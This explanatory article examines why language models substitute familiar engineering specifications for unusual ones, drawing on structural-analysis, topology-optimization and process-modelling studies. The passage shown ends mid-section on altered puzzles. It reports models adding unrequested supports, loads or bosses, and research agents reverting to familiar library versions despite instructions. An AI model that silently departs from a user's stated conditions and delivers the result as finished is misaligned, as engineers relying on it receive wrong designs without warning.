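# Why language models replace unusual specifications with familiar ones, and what this shows about hallucination in technical work

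## What does it mean for a model to replace an unusual specification with a familiar one?

Large language models can write engineering calculations and simulation code from a description in ordinary language, but sometimes the code describes a more common structure than the one requested. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) built a program around Llama-3.3 70B Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, to turn written descriptions of beams into code. Some of the beams had one support at the left end and another at mid-span, with nothing under the right half. Occasionally the model added a support under the free end. Liu and colleagues write that the model "defaults to more common structural configurations learned during its training", but they inferred this from the wrong outputs and did not test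 the cause separately.

A specification is the set of conditions in a prompt that describe what the user wants, such as geometry, supports, loads, order of steps, and parameter values. Substitution means replacing one of those conditions with a more common one.

### How a model writes a script

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a bracket. The model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, given the prompt and its own output so far. The surrounding software picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation. Because of the draw, the same prompt can lead to a correct script on one run and a wrong one on another, so Liu and colleagues ran each of their problems 500 times.

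The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and code and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions they adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. Instruction training follows. Developers now train the model on requests paired with good answers, and usually also on scores for answers of its own, so that it carries out a request instead of merely continuing the text in a likely way. (The word "Instruct" in a model's name usually marks this second stage.)

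A model's training prior is the probability it assigns to an output before taking the details of the prompt into account. Suppose, as an invented example, that 19 out of 20 supports in the training scripts are fully fixed and one in 20 can rotate. A model that had learned these frequencies, and had no information yet about the supports in the request, would give odds of 19 to 1 for the fixed version. The word "pinned" in the prompt is evidence for the rotating version. If requests for rotating supports contain that word 99 times as often as requests for fixed ones, the odds become 99 to 19 in favour of the right answer. The right answer then has a probability of about 84%, so sampling from these probabilities would still give the wrong support about one time in six. The example doesn't imply that a model does this sum explicitly, and real models may weigh a plain word like "pinned" far more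 heavily. But it shows how a model can have learned what a word means, get the condition right on most runs, and still produce the common version on some of them.

### How a script states a structure

Engineers use finite element models to calculate the forces and movements in a structure. They divide the structure into nodes, which are points, and elements, which are the members between the points, and a computer then solves the model. In *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis*, Liang, Talebi Kalaleh and Mei (2025) had language models write finite element models as scripts for OpenSeesPy, the Python version of the open-source structural analysis program OpenSees. Their simplest problem is a frame with two 4 m columns and a 6 m girder across the top. It needs four nodes and three elements.

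Larger frames repeat this unit. A bay is the space between one line of columns and the next, and a storey is one level of the frame. A complete frame with two bays and two storeys has six columns and four girders. In one of Liang and colleagues' less regular problems, the frame has two storeys in the first bay and only one in the second, which leaves five columns and three girders. The upper corner is missing on purpose, so a script that filled it in would be a substitution, describing an ordinary building frame instead of the one specified.

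The script also has to state where something holds the structure. In a flat, two-dimensional model a node can move in three ways: sideways, up and down, and by rotating. A fixed support prevents all three. A pinned support holds the node in place but lets it rotate, like a hinge. OpenSeesPy needs one line per support, and that line carries a digit for each movement. The documentation for OpenSeesPy's *fix command* gives the code: 0 for free, 1 for fixed. So for node 1 the two kinds of support look like this:

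```
ops.fix(1, 1, 1, 0)   # pinned: node 1 can rotate
ops.fix(1, 1, 1, 1)   # fixed: node 1 cannot rotate
```

The first number after the bracket is only the node's label. The last digit specifies whether the end of the beam is hinged or rigidly fixed, but the model generates that digit as it would any other token.

### A beam with the wrong ends

In this invented example, an engineer asks a language model for a script to analyse a 6 m beam carrying 10 kN per metre. The engineer specifies that both ends are pinned. The language model writes a script with a node at each end and one in the middle. It applies the load correctly but ends both support lines with a 1 instead of a 0.

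Which version is familiar depends on what the model learned from. Beams that can rotate at their ends are common in textbooks, but scripts for frames often use fully fixed supports. OpenSeesPy's own example of the command fully fixes a node, and many problems in the set by Liang and colleagues contain the sentence "All supports are fixed." The illustration assumes a model whose prior follows such scripts.

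The bending moment at a point measures how strongly the load bends the beam there. At a pinned end it must be zero, because a hinge cannot resist rotation. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Solution Method for Beam Deflections* use this to derive the moment at a distance x from the left end, which is wx(L − x)/2, where w is the load per metre and L is the length. They also show that, in the simple linear theory, holding both ends lengthwise adds no force along the beam, so the standard formulas for a "simply supported" beam apply here. Fixing the ends keeps the beam level there, which takes a moment of wL²/12 at each end and lowers the bending moment by that amount along the whole beam. At mid-span, the moment falls from 45 kNm to 45 − 30 = 15 kNm.

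The table gives both versions. The moments are calculated with the formulas in MechaniCalc's *Beam Deflection Tables*. The deflections (how far the middle of the beam sags) are calculated with LBCC's *Deflection in Simple Beams* for pinned ends and Engineering ToolBox's *Beams Fixed at Both Ends with Continuous and Point Loads* for fixed ends. The values in millimetres use the steel girder from the simplest frame of Liang and colleagues, which has a stiffness E of 2 × 10¹¹ Pa and a second moment of area I of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴.

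| | Pinned ends (requested) | Fixed ends (delivered) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moment at mid-span | wL²/8 = 45 kNm | wL²/24 = 15 kNm |
| Moment at each end | 0 | wL²/12 = 30 kNm, bending the other way |
| Upward force at each support | wL/2 = 30 kN | wL/2 = 30 kN |
| Deflection at mid-span | 5wL⁴/384EI = 15.6 mm | wL⁴/384EI = 3.1 mm |

An engineer who trusted the script would choose a beam for a largest moment of 30 kNm when the real one is 45 kNm. The error in the deflection is even larger. According to a common guideline, which LBCC also gives, a floor feels bouncy or its plaster cracks once the live load (people, furniture) makes it sag by more than 1/360 of the span, which is 16.7 mm here. If the whole 10 kN/m is treated as live load, the script's result implies that the beam could carry more than five times that load before reaching the limit, when the real beam could carry only about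 7% more.

The mistake is hard to see in the output. OpenSees accepts the script because a beam with fixed ends is a valid model. The most obvious hand check also succeeds, since the supports push up with 30 kN each in both versions and together carry the 60 kN on the beam. The end moments are the one visible clue, and they will look odd only to a reader who remembers that the engineer asked for hinges.

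### Errors that look alike

Suppose the model writes the same wrong script, digit for digit, for an engineer who asks for a 6 m beam under 10 kN/m and never mentions the supports. The script can't calculate anything without supports, so the model supplies a common kind. This is default filling, which means supplying a common value for a condition that the prompt left unstated. The guess may be poor, and the model ought to mention that it guessed, but the guess does not contradict the prompt. Since the same script can result from either substitution or default filling, a reader has to compare it with the prompt to tell which occurred.

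Default filling can even be what the user wants. Liang and colleagues put a rule into their instructions that the supports sit at height zero "unless specified otherwise". The model should drop a default when the prompt states something else, and in a substitution it fails to do so.

A syntax error is much easier to notice than a substitution. If the model leaves out the closing bracket in `ops.fix(1, 1, 1, 0)`, Python reports the error and doesn't run the script, so the engineer gets no moments at all. Other faults that stop a run are also distinct from substitution. When Liu and colleagues removed the complete worked example from their prompt, every run on their three harder test problems failed because the model left out parts of the code or put them in the wrong order. The number of such failures mostly measures how well a model can use OpenSeesPy, and gives very little evidence about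 whether it keeps an unusual support as specified.

Spatial errors are harder to separate from replacements, because they also produce scripts that run but contradict the prompt. Suppose the model writes "pinned" correctly for both supports but attaches the second one to the middle node instead of the right-hand one. Half the beam is now unsupported, and the middle support carries the entire 60 kN. The moment above that support is 45 kNm, as large as in the correct model but in the opposite direction. This is an error of position rather than a return to a more usual beam, since the result is odder than the beam in the request. Liang and colleagues found a similar error with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They told it to put loads on the left side of a frame, and it put them on all the nodes of the first floor. Part of their remedy was to specify that "left" means the nodes with the smallest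 x-coordinate. That is sensible for a model working without a picture of the frame, but it would not help a model that had placed every node correctly and then changed a pinned support to a fixed one.

Some cases are ambiguous. GPT-4o also turned a three-bay, two-storey frame into a two-bay, two-storey one. Liang and colleagues list this as a failure to lay out the structure, and they cite both weak spatial reasoning and a shortage of suitable training data as reasons why models struggle with such frames. The model may have miscounted, or it may have produced a smaller frame because those are more common in its training data. A single wrong frame fits either explanation, so telling them apart requires many runs. Miscounting should sometimes produce four bays, whereas a pull towards familiar frames should keep producing the same smaller one.

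Research on hallucination, the usual name for confident but wrong output, mainly distinguishes faithfulness errors from factuality errors. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) set out this division, and later surveys have largely kept it. A faithfulness error is output that contradicts the prompt or source it was meant to follow, while a factuality error contradicts facts about the world. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, counts departures from the constraints in a user's query as faithfulness errors. The beam with the wrong ends is a faithfulness error by that definition, whether or not "hallucination" is a good word for it. It is not a factuality error, because the script contains no false statement about mechanics. A beam with fixed ends does have a mid-span moment of wL²/24; a model that gave this formula for a pinned beam would have made a factuality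 error. But the support on the wrong node is also a faithfulness error, so the label cannot distinguish a substitution from a spatial mistake without knowledge of which version is the common one.

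## What do tests in engineering modelling show?

Since 2025, several research groups have had language models repeatedly build structural models from written descriptions, and have compared the results with known answers. They mainly wanted to know whether a language model could take over the typing that an engineer does before an analysis. None of them varied how familiar a structure was while keeping its difficulty the same. Their tests produced many wrong scripts, but only some of these are substitutions, and they have to be separated from the other errors.

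The beams of Liu and colleagues are the simplest structures in these tests. Liang and colleagues used flat building frames and ran GPT-4o five times on each of 20 problems, with detailed instructions and one solved problem in the prompt. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses 20 flat frames, but these have up to five bays, and the number of storeys often changes from one bay to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) covers ten three-dimensional buildings with setbacks, openings, and L-shaped or U-shaped plans. The language models had to write an input file for SAP2000, a commercial structural analysis program. A run counted as correct only if every monitored result was within 1% of the result from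 a model the researchers had built by hand.

Both studies led by Geng present a system that divides the work among several specialised model calls, and compare it with ordinary models. The table leaves out the multi-call systems.

| Source | Problems | Model | Runs per problem | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 kinds of beam, worked example in the prompt | Llama-3.3 70B | 500 for each load position | over 99% |
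| Liang and colleagues | 20 flat frames, worked example in the prompt | GPT-4o | 5 | 40% on three frames, 60–80% on eight, 100% on nine |
| Geng and colleagues | 20 flat frames, no worked example | Llama-3.3 70B | 10 | 0% |
| | | GPT-4o | 10 | 0% |
| | | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 37% |
| Geng and colleagues | 10 three-dimensional frames, no worked example | GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 0% |

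Liang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o solved 100% of the problems, but they counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In the five-run test, between 75 and 83 of the 100 runs were correct.

### Scripts that the software cannot read

Most of the zeros in the table come from syntax errors. In the flat-frame test by Geng and colleagues, all 200 scripts from Llama-3.3 stopped with a syntax error, and none of the 200 from GPT-4o ran either. Element definitions caused 61% of Llama-3.3's errors and 89% of GPT-4o's. Both models often left out a definition that OpenSeesPy needs before it can create a beam or column. Llama-3.3 also used element types that do not exist, perhaps because it mixed up the commands of different analysis packages. That may also be a habit from training, but it affects how the script is written rather than which frame it describes.

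With one solved problem in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote a working OpenSeesPy script for each of Liang and colleagues' 20 frames, though not on every run. Those frames are smaller, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a score of 0% reflects a model's knowledge of the library more than its reading of the description.

This applies even more to the three-dimensional test. SAP2000 reads its input as tables and identifies each one by its exact name. It could import only 4% of the files from GPT-5.4 and 47% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 therefore could not have scored above 4%, even if it had interpreted every building correctly. Many of the imported files had further errors, such as wrong field names or missing load definitions, that prevented the analysis. The multi-agent system that Geng and colleagues built had a template of SAP2000 syntax in its prompts, while the two comparison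 models received only a description of the building and an instruction to write the script.

### Frames with the wrong shape

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are more informative because it usually got the syntax right. In the flat-frame test, 177 of its 200 scripts (88.5%) ran, but only 74 were correct. So about half of all its scripts ran but produced wrong results, mostly because the frame had the wrong shape. Were these wrong frames of a more common type than the ones specified?

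Geng and colleagues show three of the incorrect frames, labelling each by the number of storeys in its bays from left to right. In a 5-3-2-4-1 frame, Gemini left out nodes and, as a result, part of a storey. In a 2-3-3-2-5 frame, it connected the third bay directly to the fifth. In a 2-4-3-5-1 frame, it misplaced a beam and gave the third bay an extra storey. This last error might make the frame slightly more regular by levelling the roofline between the second and third bays. The other two errors made the frames stranger than the ones in the prompts.

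The researchers corrected the syntax by hand and drew the frames to see what structures Llama-3.3 and GPT-4o had produced. The prompt called for a plain grid of columns and girders, but one of the Llama-3.3 frames had diagonal members, like a truss, and GPT-4o also added diagonals to a 3-4-3 frame. Trusses are common structures, but this kind of building ordinarily has a plain frame, so adding diagonals moved the design away from the common form. In another case, Llama-3.3 modelled every bay as a separate frame, with no shared columns between neighbours. This error does return to the simplest frame, the single bay, but a row of unconnected single bays is not a common building, and Geng and colleagues attributed the error to a poor grasp of how members share nodes.

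GPT-4o's scores in the tests by Liang and colleagues don't follow familiarity closely either. The solved problem in the prompt had no pitched roof, diagonal braces or beams extending beyond the columns. Seven of the test frames had at least one of these features, and GPT-4o still got five of the seven right in all five runs. Yet it failed at least once on a plain frame with one bay and two storeys, and at least once on problem 3, which is the solved problem with one of its two loads removed. The number of storeys predicts the scores better. GPT-4o failed at least once on each of the eight two-storey problems and got a perfect score on nine of the twelve others.

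GPT-4o seems to do worse on asymmetric frames. The three problems on which it scored 40%, or two correct runs out of five, all have two storeys in one bay and one in the other. It got three or four runs right on a fourth frame of this kind, but with so few runs, a difference between two and three could easily be chance. If it had been falling back on the ordinary frame, it should have filled in the missing upper corner and produced six columns and four girders instead of five and three. The failures that Liang and colleagues describe look different. In one, GPT-4o left out a node and the upper storey stayed incomplete, and in another it connected a member wrongly.

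Two cases in which GPT-4o built two bays instead of three are better candidates for substitution. One is the regular three-bay, two-storey frame mentioned earlier. Its prompt also specified eight columns and six girders, which rules out a two-bay frame because that would have six and four. However, the solved problem in the prompt had a single bay, and the model may have drifted towards that example rather than towards something it learned in training. That can't explain the other case, a 3-2-3 frame in the test by Geng and colleagues, because that prompt contained no solved problem. But each paper shows only a single run, and neither counts how often the model built too few bays and how often too many, so the model may simply have miscounted.

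In the three-dimensional test, GPT-5.4 also got a number of bays wrong in an atrium. The prompt describes a building using a grid that gives the number of storeys in each cell, with 0 for an opening. One building had an atrium that took up three of the five bays in the middle row. In one run, GPT-5.4 left all five bays open. In another, it recognised part of the atrium but included floor slabs in some bays and left them out of others. Buildings more commonly have a smaller atrium or none, so widening the atrium did not make the building more typical. The model may have widened it partly because a row of five zeros is a simpler pattern than a row with three. But the two runs went wrong in different ways, which looks more like an unreliable reading of the grid than a steady preference. In the errors that Geng and colleagues show for Gemini 3.1 Pro, many girders are missing.

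### Supports and loads that nobody requested

Of the structural errors in these studies, the extra support that Liu and colleagues found under the free end of a beam is the clearest candidate for a substitution, because beams supported at both ends are more common. One of their 10 m beams has supports at the left end and at mid-span, and carries a load of 10 kN on its free right end. To stop the beam tipping over the middle support, the left support has to hold it down with 10 kN. The middle support has to push up with 20 kN, and the bending moment there is 50 kNm. If the script adds a support under the right end, that support carries the whole load and the beam doesn't bend. As with the pinned beam, the hand check on the forces would not reveal the mistake.

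Liu and colleagues describe a second error in the same system. They specified a point load and a distributed load between 1 m and 2 m from the left end, and the model sometimes extended the distributed load to cover 0 to 2 m. At 10 kN/m, this adds 10 kN to the total load, so the hand check would catch this error. Liu and colleagues attribute it to difficulty in reading combined loads. The model could also have substituted a more familiar load, since loads that start at the end of the beam may be more common than ones that start a metre along, but the results don't show which explanation is correct.

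They do not report how often each error occurred. The model was right in over 99% of runs, so any set of 500 had at most four wrong runs, counting errors of every kind. On three further beams, all with a free end and one with loads pushing upwards, 1,497 of 1,500 runs were correct. Llama-3.3 therefore nearly always left the free end free when the prompt included worked examples. It is not known how often it would do so if asked for code without examples.

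Liu and colleagues also tested the bare model by asking it for the support forces directly, without code. With a support at each end of the beam, its average accuracy was between 73% and 94%, depending on the loads. With the second support at mid-span, accuracy dropped sharply once the load moved beyond it, and in one combination of loads it fell below 10%. Unfamiliarity seems to explain part of this drop, but an overhanging beam is also harder to calculate, because one support may have to pull down. In one of the three wrong answers that the researchers reproduce, the model shared a load equally between two supports although the load stood directly above one of them. Equal shares are correct for the textbook case of a load in the middle, so this error fits the familiarity explanation, but the other two wrong answers contain a slip in algebra and a force in the wrong direction.

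A reply from GPT-4o shows more openly a familiar calculation replacing the requested one. Liang and colleagues gave the model their simplest frame without the instructions or the solved problem. GPT-4o treated the girder as a beam on simple supports instead of modelling the frame. It calculated a maximum moment of 45 kNm and a deflection of 15.6 mm, the same values as for the pinned beam in the earlier example, which has the same length, load and stiffness. But the columns in this frame restrain the ends of the girder. In the reference solution, the end moments are 12.2 and 16.0 kNm, which lowers the mid-span moment to about 31 kNm. GPT-4o also treated the left column as if it stood alone, and estimated that its top would move sideways by 13.3 mm, when the correct value is 2.0 mm.

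GPT-4o labelled these results as approximations and recommended proper software for an exact analysis. An engineer who read the whole reply would know that the model had simplified the problem, whereas a wrong digit in a script's support line comes with no such label. The model may also have chosen the simple formulas because it could not solve the frame by hand. When the researchers added "Use code" to the request, GPT-4o wrote its own solver, which calculated that the top of the frame would move sideways by about 5 × 10²⁷ metres.

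Invented loads appeared again in the three-dimensional study. The part of Geng and colleagues' multi-agent system that handled loads sometimes added loads that were not in the description and sometimes left out loads that were. The researchers attribute both errors to the model losing information in a very long input. Falling back on a standard set of loads could also produce both errors, but every building in the test had the same kinds of load, so there was no unusual loading to replace.

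### The supports are always fixed

These frame studies cannot show whether a model reproduces an unusual support as specified, because all 50 problems use fixed supports. Liang and colleagues wrote 20 of them, and Geng and colleagues wrote the other 30, made up of 20 flat frames and ten three-dimensional ones. A model that ignored the sentence about supports and always wrote "fixed" would lose no marks.

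A later study has the same limitation. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a multi-agent system that wrote scripts for three analysis programs, using the same 20 flat frames. The system scored at least 90% on every problem with every program. It can record pinned and roller supports (a roller holds a beam up but lets it slide sideways), but every frame in the test has a fixed base. A high score on these frames is therefore good evidence that the system can assemble an irregular grid, but no evidence of how it would handle the pinned beam.

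The loads and materials hardly vary in the Geng benchmarks either, so any unusual conditions must come from the geometry. Some of the frames are based on famous buildings, the 3-2-3 frame on Notre-Dame de Paris and the 3-4-3 frame on a pavilion of the Louvre. For the five-bay frames, the researchers chose the number of storeys in each bay at random. Such frames are probably rare in training data, but they also have more nodes and more places where a rule for the previous bay no longer applies. When Gemini fails on a 5-3-2-4-1 frame, the frame's rarity and its difficulty explain the failure equally well.

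None of these studies compared errors on pinned and fixed supports, which would have been a much simpler way to separate the two explanations. Changing "fixed" to "pinned" in the description changes one digit per support in an OpenSeesPy script and leaves every node and member where it was. If a model wrote the wrong digit more often for pinned supports than for fixed ones, poor spatial reasoning could not be the reason.

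### Newer models and complete design briefs

*From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests newer models than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and uses a more suitable scoring method. Yang and Wang gave 50 written briefs for mechanical parts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In topology optimization, an engineer defines a block of space, the supports, the loads and the share of the block that material may fill. A program then calculates where the material should go to make the part as stiff as possible. The language model only had to turn the brief into a structured specification, which Yang and Wang compared with a reference version, including the supports, the loads and any regions that must stay solid or empty. Their score directly measures whether the model followed the brief, rather than whether it could produce the file format of a commercial program.

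Of the 50 briefs, 40 were complete and seven left out a fact that the design depended on. The other three described a problem with no solution, so the right response was to refuse. In the text-only condition, the model wrote the whole specification at once. In the other conditions, it had tools to build the specification step by step, check it and view a picture of it.

| Model | Condition | Right, out of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered as finished |
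| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Text only | 37 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Tools, no questions allowed | 44 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Text only | 42 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Tools, questions allowed | 46 | 4 |

(Yang and Wang did not run Claude Opus 5.5 with tools but without questions, so the second and fourth rows are not comparable.)

Again, most of the failures were not substitutions. In the text-only condition, GPT-6.1-Sol failed on 13 briefs. On 12 it refused or gave no valid specification, for example by describing a washer as a cylinder of zero length, and on the other it guessed how much material to allow. With tools, it delivered six wrong specifications. Five were for incomplete briefs, where Yang and Wang had told the model to make an assumption and not to ask, so it was filling in defaults as instructed.

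In the remaining case, one of 40 complete briefs, GPT-6.1-Sol added solid bosses at the supports of a television bracket, which the brief had not requested. A boss is a thickened block of material around a screw or bolt, and many bolted parts have them. An engineer might plausibly add one, but this changes the problem because the program must then keep material there whether or not it is useful. Extra material can also make a wrong design look better. Of the six wrong specifications, two added solid regions and one made a required clearance too small. These three designs used roughly 3–10% more material than intended and seemed 0.7–2.5% stiffer than the reference.

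The same thing happened when Yang and Wang repeated the test under other conditions, for instance without feedback from their automatic checks, or with a request to label the source of every value. GPT-6.1-Sol got the television bracket wrong in four of these later runs, and in at least one of them it added washer pads and a plate. In other runs it added bosses to a pillow block, which holds a bearing, and a solid skin and screw bosses to a shelf bracket. Both of those briefs were complete, and the model had got both right in the first tool-assisted run. A pull towards the usual design would explain why the errors keep going in the same direction, while miscounting or poor spatial reasoning would not explain this well.

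It is less clear that they count as substitutions. The brief for the television bracket doesn't forbid bosses. An extra boss contradicts the brief if the brief is meant to list everything the part should have, but it only fills a gap if the brief leaves the details around the screws open. The two authors judged the disputed outputs separately, and Wang marked the bracket as wrong but Yang accepted it. They agreed on 33 of the 41 disputed outputs. Claude Opus 5.5's text-only score depends heavily on such judgements, and would be anywhere from 37 to 44 under other ways of combining the two verdicts.

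Two of the four wrong specifications from Claude Opus 5.5 with tools were guesses on incomplete briefs. The other two were unit errors. The model worked in kilonewtons and millimetres but gave the material's stiffness in megapascals, which made the material 1,000 times too stiff. In a later run, it made the same error by giving 210,000, the usual value for steel when forces are in newtons, instead of 210. The model may have reproduced a familiar number where it no longer applied, but people make this kind of mistake too, and three cases are too few to say more.

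GPT-6.1-Sol refused all three impossible briefs, both with text only and with tools, which is evidence against a strong pull towards ordinary designs. One brief describes a bracket that slides freely along a rail while a force pushes it along the rail, so nothing holds it in place. A model with a strong pull towards ordinary, properly supported parts might add an end stop and continue. However, the prompts explicitly allowed the model to refuse, and two of the briefs mention the free movement in words. In the third, a valve bracket, the conflict has to be worked out from the coordinates.

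Half of the other briefs follow well-known families of test problems, and Yang and Wang note that a model's knowledge of common benchmarks may have helped it. The first nine in their supplement are mostly conventional: a block fixed to a wall, a beam on two supports, a bridge deck, a shaft under torsion, an L-shaped bracket, a motor mount. Some have special requirements, such as a small bridge with an empty duct running across it, but the supports are generally the ones an engineer would expect. The briefs also weren't written in pairs that differ only in whether a condition is common. One error in 40 complete briefs is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often GPT-6.1-Sol departs from an ordinary brief when it has tools. The rate could be higher for unusual briefs, and this test would not show it.

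### Other simulation and research code

SimulCost, a benchmark in which language models choose parameters for physics simulations, describes a related error called "prior bias", the tendency to pick standard values whatever the conditions of the problem. If the prompt leaves the value to the model, this is default filling as defined here, but a harmful form of it. For instance, the right length for a time step depends on how fast the fluid moves, so a model that always picks the same usual value is ignoring information in the prompt.

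A 2026 study of MOOSE, an open-source framework for simulating coupled physical processes, reports a case closer to substitution. The language model was asked to model compressible flow, in which the density of the fluid can change, but it used the familiar transport term for incompressible flow. For a substance with concentration c in a fluid with velocity u, the full transport term is ∇·(cu) = u·∇c + c∇·u. The first part describes the fluid carrying the substance along, and the second describes the substance thinning out where the fluid expands. The second part is zero in an incompressible fluid, so textbooks on such flows leave it out. If a gas with an even concentration expands at a rate of 10% per second, the concentration should begin to fall by 10% per second, but without the second part it stays constant. Both forms are valid mathematics, so nothing would cause a solver to reject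 the wrong one.

The closest match to the definition of substitution involves software libraries. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes attempts to have AI agents carry out research projects on their own. The agents went back to well-known versions of libraries despite instructions to use others. The condition was stated in the prompt, the replacement was the more common option, and no spatial reasoning was involved. However, an agent can also switch for practical reasons, such as when the requested version fails to install, and a handful of projects cannot show how often a library's familiarity was the cause.

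## Does it still happen when only the familiarity of the task is changed?

Irregular building frames are both rarer and harder than plain ones. To separate the effects of rarity and difficulty, a test needs pairs of tasks that take the same work, one common in training data and one uncommon. A lower score on the uncommon task suggests that familiarity matters, but the wrong answers are better evidence, because a model that substitutes the familiar task should make mistakes that resemble answers to it.

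### Business processes that run backwards

In *Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Kourani, Antonov and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with business process models, which are diagrams showing which steps in a company's routine work come first, which happen at the same time and which are optional. Many companies handle orders and complaints similarly, so a language model's training data probably includes many descriptions of the usual order. Kourani and colleagues use "knowledge-driven hallucination" to mean output that contradicts the given evidence because the model's general knowledge overrode it.

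The experiment used four processes: a sales order (8 steps), complaint handling (9), a booking system (13) and an internal audit (24). Each process had three versions. The standard version follows the usual order, the reversed version runs the same steps backwards, and the shuffled version keeps the shape of the diagram but swaps the names of the steps at random.

In the standard sales process, the company first receives an inquiry. Staff then collect the customer's information and address any concerns, in either order. If the customer is still interested, staff help them choose a product and give them a quote. If the customer accepts, staff place the order, record it and send a confirmation. The reversed process may begin with the confirmation and always ends with the inquiry. In the shuffled process, staff collect the customer's information first, place the order around the time they receive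 the inquiry, and confirm the order before they give a quote.

The test used ten language models released between August 2024 and July 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Each model received every version twice, once as a written description and once as a summary of an event log, a record of the order in which the steps happened in individual cases. The prompt also listed the exact name of every step, so the model only had to work out how the steps fit together.

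Kourani and colleagues compared each output with all three versions and noted which one it resembled most. They compared the processes by their "footprints", which list the steps that can directly follow one another and those that can happen in parallel. The standard sales process has eight direct successions, such as the order following the quote. It also has one parallel pair, which counts once in each direction, so its footprint has ten entries. Reversing the process flips the eight successions but leaves the parallel pair unchanged. The standard and reversed footprints therefore share two of 18 distinct entries, a similarity of 2/18 = 0.11. This matches the published scores, in which an output that reproduced the standard process perfectly scored 1.00 against the standard version and 0.11 against the reversed one.

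An output counted as a clear reversion if the model was given a reversed or shuffled process but produced something closest to the standard one. With the ordinary prompt, models clearly reverted in 27 of 80 cases with text and 20 of 80 with logs (ten models, four processes and two unusual versions in each). The table splits these counts by version and adds the average similarity between the output and the process in the prompt, calculated from the published scores.

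| Input | Version in the prompt | Average similarity to that version | Clear reversions, out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Standard | 0.53 | – |
| Text | Reversed | 0.46 | 14 |
| Text | Shuffled | 0.21 | 13 |
| Event log | Standard | 0.75 | – |
| Event log | Reversed | 0.32 | 20 |
| Event log | Shuffled | 0.56 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.80 on the standard descriptions, the highest of the ten models, but only 0.33 on the reversed ones and 0.11 on the shuffled ones. A perfect score on the complaint process raised the 0.33 average. Gemini scored about 0.1 on each of the other three reversed descriptions, where it went back to the standard order. It also went back to the standard order for all four reversed logs. On the sales log, in which every case ends with the inquiry, the outputs of Gemini, o3, Kimi K2 and two other models matched the standard process perfectly.

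The models also erred only toward the standard process. Across the 80 cases with a standard process, no model's output was closer to the reversed or shuffled version than to the standard one. If the models had just been careless about the direction of the arrows in a log, they should have reversed some of the standard processes.

### How much of this is familiarity?

The shuffled logs are the best control for difficulty because they differ from the standard logs only in having their names swapped. All ten models scored lower on the shuffled logs, so familiar names do help a model reconstruct a process. But no model clearly substituted the standard process for the shuffled one.

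All 20 reversions from logs came from reversed logs. One possible reason is that reversing a log keeps familiar steps next to each other. Placing an order is still next to recording it, so the model can recognise the process and then supply the usual direction. Shuffling breaks up most of these pairs, which makes the process harder to recognise. Kourani and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, a model is most likely to revert when a request closely resembles something common, and less likely to when the request is very unfamiliar.

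They suggest that logs produced fewer reversions than text because a log is less ambiguous. That seems plausible, although the reversions from logs were more complete. Of the 20 outputs that reverted from logs, 18 had a similarity of at least 0.5 to the standard process, compared with 11 of the 27 from text.

The text results depend heavily on the individual description. All ten models followed the reversed complaint process, but seven reverted on the shuffled one. For the booking system, all ten reverted on the reversed description and only two on the shuffled one. Kourani and colleagues rewrote the descriptions by hand, and some of the rewrites are awkward. The reversed sales description, for example, mentions halfway through that all the previous steps can be skipped. Such a text may be harder for a model to follow as well as less familiar, so the text half of the experiment controls for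 difficulty less well than the shuffled logs do.

The scoring has weaknesses too. It only ranks the three versions, so a poor output can count as a reversion. When Command R, an older model from Cohere, received the reversed booking description, its output had a similarity of 0.12 to the standard process and 0.02 to each of the others. This case is one of the 27, though the output hardly resembles any of the three versions. Kourani and colleagues left out 13 cases in which all three scores were below 0.1. Of these, 12 came from Command R and GPT-4.1 nano, and some of the 13 may have been failed attempts at the standard process. The paper also gives only one score per case, so it doesn't show how often a model would repeat the same error.

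A bigger problem for applying this to engineering is that the unusual processes are absurd, such as confirming an order before the inquiry arrives. A human analyst might also suspect a mistake there, although a good analyst would ask before changing it. A beam with pinned ends gives no such reason for suspicion. The experiment therefore varied both how familiar and how sensible the process was, and the rate of reversion could well be lower for a request that is only uncommon. An explicit instruction to disregard background knowledge roughly halved the number of reversions, but 23 remained. The drop suggests that some reversions were attempts to correct an apparent error.

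### Famous puzzles with a detail changed

Altered puzzles avoid part of this problem, because the new version can make sense and be easier than the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) takes 97 well-known puzzles and changes each one slightly so that the answer becomes obvious.

One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two of the counts must reach zero, so the difference between those two must have been a multiple of 3 at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so it is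 impossible. The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can then meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings they are all maroon.

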